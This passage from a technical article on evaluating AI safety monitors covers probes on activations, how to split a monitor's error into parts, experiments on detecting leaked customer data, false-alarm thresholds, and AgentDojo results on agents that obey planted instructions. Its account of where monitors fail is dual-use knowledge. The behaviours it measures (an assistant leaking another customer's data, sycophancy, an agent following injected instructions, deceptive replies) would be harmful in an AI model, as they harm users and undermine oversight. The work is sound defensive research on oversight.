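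Those labels did not carry over well to new kinds of problems. When Levy and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on a third, the correlations for OLMo were between 0.005 and 0.242. After up to about 600 more training steps on the new dataset, they rose to between 0.193 and 0.539. An untuned forecaster would have made the model's behaviour look much less predictable than it was, much as the transferred probe did on GPT-OSS.

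### Open stand-ins for a closed model

An auditor could run a closed model's transcripts through an open model and fit a probe on the open model's activations. None of the update studies above tests this, because their probes always read the activations of the model they monitor. Since the open model computes its activations from the transcript, the probe has no more information than a text-only monitor. It may make the text easier to use, but it can't reveal a withheld system prompt or a goal that exists only in the closed model's weights.

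The results for OLMo suggest that starting from the monitored model's own weights works better than starting from random ones. This comparison doesn't include starting from a different trained model, as an auditor would. To measure how good a stand-in is, the company would have to fit a probe on its own model's activations, using the same transcripts and labels as the auditor, and compare the two scores.

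## Finding why a monitor falls short and deciding what to do

The auditor's monitor has an AUROC of 0.78, 22 points below a perfect score. The right response might be to rewrite the monitor's instructions, ask the company for more data, or accept that nobody could predict the label much better. This headroom alone doesn't show which response is right, because it includes both errors from poor inputs and errors from using good inputs badly. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of error with one more reference score.

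### Three sources of error

In the earlier example of noisy bits, the best accuracy from the model's state is 0.90 and the best from the monitor's input is 0.74. The monitor has an accuracy of 0.68, as it would if it followed its input three-quarters of the time and guessed otherwise. Its error rate is therefore

0.32 = 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.06

The 0.10 is unrevealed error, which remains even for someone who reads the state perfectly. The 0.16 is input loss, the extra error that comes from having the monitor's noisy bit instead of the state. The 0.06 is unused signal, which the monitor receives but wastes. In the earlier notation,

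1 − monitor's score = [1 − A(*H*)] + [A(*H*) − A(*M*)] + [A(*M*) − monitor's score]

The input loss is negative if the monitor has useful information that the state lacks, such as customer complaints. Using the combined ceiling A(*M*, *H*) in place of A(*H*) prevents this.

Better use of the same input can remove only the 0.06, and removing the 0.16 requires better input. The 0.10 will remain unless someone finds information outside the recorded state or chooses a more predictable label.

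An oracle probe estimates the ceiling, but estimating A(*M*) also requires the strongest predictor that anyone can train on the monitor's own input with the same labels. Suppose the engineers fine-tune a large language model on labelled transcripts and it reaches 0.88 on fresh data, while their oracle probe reaches 0.91. The auditor's 22 points then divide into 9 of unrevealed error, 3 of input loss and 10 of unused signal.

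Apart from sampling error, the 10 points of unused signal can only be an underestimate, because a score of 0.88 has been shown to be possible from transcripts. The figures for input loss and unrevealed error are less certain, because a better text predictor would move points from input loss to unused signal, and a better probe would move points from unrevealed error to input loss.

With complete transcripts from a known model, the true input loss is zero, as shown earlier, so the measured 3 points would come from information that the text predictor failed to extract. Using activations could still be the most efficient way to gain those points.

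### A bound for monitors that read one transcript

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, divides a monitor's error in a related way. (This is Xin Xu, not the Xu of the usable-information framework.) Suppose a monitor approves or blocks each transcript. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of transcripts from harmless runs and *P*₁ the distribution from harmful ones. The total-variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P*₀ and *P*₁ give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Any monitor that reads a single transcript satisfies

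balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The bound holds because, if the monitor approves the transcripts in a set *S*, its balanced accuracy is 1/2 + [*P*₀(*S*) − *P*₁(*S*)]/2, and the difference in brackets can't exceed TV. A monitor reaches the bound if it blocks exactly the transcripts that are more probable under *P*₁. Xu notes that the inequality is a classical result. The new part is measuring how far real monitors fall below the bound.

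In the noisy-bit example, the monitor's bit is 1 for 74% of deceptive replies and 26% of honest ones. The distance is 0.48, so the bound is 0.74, which equals A(*M*).

The bound assumes a monitor that knows both distributions. Xu therefore also considers a class *V* of monitors with limited background knowledge, and writes TV(*V*) for the largest difference that a monitor in the class can achieve. The error then splits into

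- irreducible error: (1 − TV)/2
- a knowledge deficit: (TV − TV(*V*))/2
- a utilisation deficit: 1/2 + TV(*V*)/2 − balanced accuracy

The irreducible error covers everything the monitor's input can't reveal. In the noisy-bit example it is 0.26, the sum of the unrevealed error and the input loss. Without an oracle, an evaluator can't tell how much of this error a richer input would remove. But the other two terms split the unused signal into a knowledge deficit, which calls for giving the monitor facts, and a utilisation deficit, which calls for better instructions or training.

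### Monitors that miss an obvious leak

Xu measured these deficits on an artificial task where the bound has an exact value. In the task, a service stores personal data for many customers. One customer asks for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. The monitor must decide whether that value belongs to another customer.

In the hardest version, the customer's own value and the other customer's value come from the same small pool, and a coin flip decides which is which. No monitor can tell from a single transcript whether the assistant leaked a value, so TV is 0. In easier versions, some of the leaked values come from the wrong kind of record. For example, the assistant might give "O+", a blood type, as a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks that contain such mismatched values.

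When every leak had the wrong type, a 20-line program that checked each value against the pool for its field scored 100%, while nine language-model monitors averaged 60.9% and the best of them reached 70%. When TV was 0, all nine scored at chance, which is the best possible result in that case.

Most of the shortfall came from missing instructions. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The same instruction barely changed the average when TV was 0 (50.3% before and 49.2% after), so it had not revealed the answer in some other way. The remaining 16 points are unexplained and could reflect a lack of capability.

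Another control produced a pure knowledge deficit. The leaked values were of the right type but followed a pattern that only the experimenter knew. TV was still 1, but the models scored 49.8%, because ordinary knowledge about addresses was not enough to spot the pattern.

Xu then returned to transcripts that reveal nothing and varied the information and the instructions separately. Some monitors received a second run of the same request with other customers' data changed, and others received the customer's true stored value. The rule was to compare the values and block if they differed. Monitors with only one transcript had to imagine the second run.

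| Monitor receives | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Better input alone gave a modest gain, and the rule alone gave none. An auditor who got better data and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that the data were useless, when the monitor also needed the rule for using them.

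The remedy doesn't carry over reliably. On a similar test for sycophancy, the second run and the rule together gave an average of 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).

This is a preprint by a single author, the task is synthetic, and the monitors are older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3. Newer models may notice the mismatched types without help. Xu found no link between capability and the size of the gap, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

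An early version of the study had a flaw that a simple predictor, like those that set a floor, would have exposed. Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where a comparison made sense. Two language-model judges had still certified that no single transcript gave away the answer. Fixing the pairs overturned three findings. For example, the average for monitors with the stored value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%.

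### Interface failure and observability failure

*BehaviorBench*, the benchmark on people's decisions in prediction markets, uses its oracles to distinguish two kinds of failure. In an interface failure, the system could have used more of the evidence if the input had presented it in the right form. In an observability failure, even strong structured signals can't determine the answer because it depends on something missing from the records, such as a trader's hidden constraints.

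In the benchmark's main results, GPT-5.4's accuracy depended on the form of the input. When predicting which side of a market a user would end up on, it was 70.8% accurate from the user's recent history and 73.2% accurate from a written profile based on past behaviour. The history was more useful for predicting the direction of the user's next trade, with 75.4% accuracy compared with 69.1% from the profile. A profile leaves out details of recent trades that seem to matter for the next one.

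GPT-5.4 made most of its errors on the same cases whichever form of history it received. These may be observability failures, but GPT-5.4's own weaknesses could also explain the overlap, since it made all the predictions. If a well-fitted oracle also failed on those cases, and the labels were sound, that would strengthen the case for observability failures.

In the three-part split, observability failure is unrevealed error. Interface failure is usually unused signal, since the evidence is available but the monitor can't use it in that form. EleutherAI's entry in the lie-detection competition fixed an interface failure by having the judge rewrite each reply as a list of claims, along with other changes to its procedure.

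### Reading the ceiling at a usable false-alarm rate

All three parts depend on the metric, and a monitor can look poor on AUROC while working well at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose an oracle gives deceptive and honest replies normally distributed scores with the same spread, and has an AUROC of 0.85. The averages must then be 1.466 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies lies 2.326 standard deviations above their average, so the oracle catches

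Φ(1.466 − 2.326) = Φ(−0.86) = 19.5%

of deceptive replies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A monitor might rank 60% of deceptive replies above every honest one but score the other 40% no differently from honest replies. Its AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, lower than the oracle's. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it would catch 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 60.4% of deceptive replies, three times as many as the oracle.

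| False-alarm rate | Caught by oracle (AUROC 0.85) | Caught by monitor (AUROC 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5% | 60.4% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 57.3% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 73.4% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 80.0% |

The monitor has 5 points of headroom by AUROC, but −41 points at a 1% false-alarm rate. The oracle starts to outperform the monitor only when the false-alarm rate reaches about 15%.

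The relevant false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million replies. Only 2% of the oracle's alarms and 6% of the monitor's would be correct. If each alarm blocks a reply, even a 1% rate may be too high. If an alarm only sends the reply to a second monitor, 20% may be acceptable, and the oracle would be the better choice at that rate.

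### Why only an optimal score wins at every threshold

The upper-bound argument applies to the best possible oracle's recall at any fixed false-alarm rate. The table doesn't contradict it, because the table shows results for the fitted oracle, which may fall short of the best possible one.

Suppose the operator sets a limit on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest replies that get flagged. Flagging every reply with a certain input adds the share of honest replies that have this input to the false-alarm rate, and catches the share of deceptive replies that have it. The operator catches the most deceptive replies by ranking inputs by the ratio of the deceptive share to the honest share and flagging them, highest first, until the limit is reached. Raising the limit only adds more inputs from further down the ranking, so the same ranking is best at every false-alarm rate.

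This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the ratio of gain to cost is the likelihood ratio. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* notes that an operator may have to flag some tied cases at random to use the budget exactly. Ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by the true probability of the label given the input. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* concludes that no other score computed from the same input can beat this ranking at any false-alarm rate.

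Two imperfect scores have no such guarantee, so which one is ahead can change with the false-alarm rate. In the example, either the probe uses the state badly at the top of its ranking, or the monitor's input contains information that the recorded state lacks. A well-fitted combined oracle would address both problems and should catch at least 60% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Ordinary training partly causes weak performance at the top of the ranking, because it minimises the average error over all examples, and the few honest replies with the highest scores have little effect on that average. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one experiment instead trained a predictor of refusals to rank well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This evidence is weak, because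 the test results were already known, and a version trained for a 5% limit lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### How many harmless cases a 1% limit needs

An operator has to set the threshold using a sample of harmless cases. The safest choice is the highest score in the sample. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed 1% only if every case in the sample falls outside the top 1% of harmless scores. With *n* independent cases, the probability of that is 0.99 to the power *n*. To keep it at 5% or below, the operator needs

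*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

or 299 harmless cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the general formula, log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit on false alarms and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With the same 5% risk, a 10% limit requires 29 cases, a 5% limit requires 59 and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

With only 299 harmless cases, the bare minimum, the threshold is usually much stricter than necessary. The highest of the 299 scores typically gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, at which the oracle in the example catches only 9% of deceptive replies instead of 19.5%. With 1,000 harmless cases, the operator could use the fifth-highest score, which gives a rate of about 0.5%. A monitor can therefore seem weak because too few harmless cases were used to set its threshold.

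The cases also need to be independent, and each should be the unit that an alarm stops. If an alarm on any reply stops the whole conversation, the operator should count conversations, because each reply is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per opportunity becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent opportunities, and a 1% rate becomes nearly 10%. The operator should therefore take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold using those maxima.

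### False alarms on new data

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail if the test data differ from the sample used to choose it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* fixed thresholds in advance for four prediction tasks and then tested them. One task uses the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. The others are predicting whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent in AgentDojo will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a web agent will fail. The table gives the results for monitors that read activations.

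| Task | Harmless cases for threshold | AUROC | False alarms / recall at 5% limit | False alarms / recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Web agent failures | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

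On high-stakes conversations, the thresholds were far stricter than the limits allowed, which probably lowered recall. The 18.7% false-alarm rate on planted instructions comes from 14 alarms on 75 harmless test cases. If those cases had come from the same distribution as the sample, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been 0.17%, so the two must have differed. A text-based monitor of the same agent reached 20%, so the problem wasn't specific to activation-based monitors.

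The web agent has no threshold because a 10% limit requires at least 29 harmless cases and it has only 23. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so reporting a 0% false-alarm rate would make it look successful when it does nothing.

A high AUROC did little to predict these outcomes. Another probe for planted instructions, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

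A small gain in AUROC can also come with a large gain in recall. On high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a monitor based on word patterns raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised recall at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2%. The 95% interval for the recall gain was 15 to 43 points. An auditor who saw only the AUROC difference might have decided that activations weren't worth requesting.

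These four case studies used fairly small models, and there were fewer harmful AgentDojo cases than the planned minimum. The studies show that such failures occur but not how often.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one kind of task. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, the text-based monitor's overall rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks using Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the rate was 14.3%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, recommends reporting recall for each family of attacks at a strict false-alarm limit. It also recommends measuring the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic like that in deployment.

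### What access to activations costs

If most of the shortfall is input loss, the auditor has to ask for inputs the monitor doesn't already receive. Withheld text and output probabilities are worth trying before activations, because they are easier to supply and can account for much of a probe's advantage.

A monitor could also be given a repeated run to compare with the original, but this comparison can miss leaks or flag harmless replies. In Xu's leak experiments, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because a model's wording varies between runs.

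A probe adds almost no computation for a company that already runs the model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor with similar accuracy. Storage is a larger burden. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 4 to 41 megabytes per batch, depending on the length of the text.

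For an outside auditor, the main difficulties are probably legal and practical. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that someone with the model and one layer's activations at every token can reconstruct the text, so activations need the same protection as the conversations. The auditor also needs labelled examples, and has to check the probe and its threshold after every model update.

The company could instead run the probe and give the auditor one score per reply, which would require transferring less data. The auditor would then have to trust that the company ran the agreed probe on the real activations. Replaying a random sample of conversations under supervision would help check this without transferring all the activations.

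To judge whether access to activations is worth these drawbacks, the evaluator should compare a combined oracle with the best predictor trained on text, at the false-alarm rate in use. Comparing it with the current monitor would attribute gains to activations that could come from using the text better. In the auditor's case, the combined oracle's AUROC is 3 points higher than the best text predictor's and 13 points higher than the current monitor's.

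A company with access to the model's internals can use a probe and a text monitor together. McKenzie and colleagues ran a probe on every conversation, sent those with middling scores to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. This did better than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. Combining them helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, so the two were making different mistakes.

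### From pattern to action

The evaluator can compare four scores on the same test cases: the floor, the monitor, the best predictor trained on the monitor's input, and the combined oracle. The table shows five patterns using invented AUROCs. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms should compare recall at that limit instead. The evaluator shouldn't base a decision on a gap smaller than its margin of error.

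| Pattern | Floor | Monitor | Best on same input | Oracle | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Check the labels, and try other layers, tokens and probes. If the ceiling stays low, look for evidence from outside the model, choose a more predictable label, or rely on other safeguards. |
| High ceiling, poor inputs | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.93 | Ask for withheld text or output probabilities. If a large gap remains, obtain activations or a probe score from the company, and budget for labels, secure handling and checks after each update. |
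| High ceiling, poor use of inputs | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.93 | Tell the monitor what to check, present the input differently, or train the monitor on labelled examples. Activations would add little on this metric. |
| Monitor above the oracle | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | Stop treating the oracle's score as a ceiling. Add the monitor's score to the oracle's inputs, try stronger probes, and recompute earlier headroom figures. |
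| Narrow range | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Leave out the share recovered. Test on data where the simple inputs don't give away the label. If they give it away in real traffic too, the simple predictor may be good enough to deploy. |
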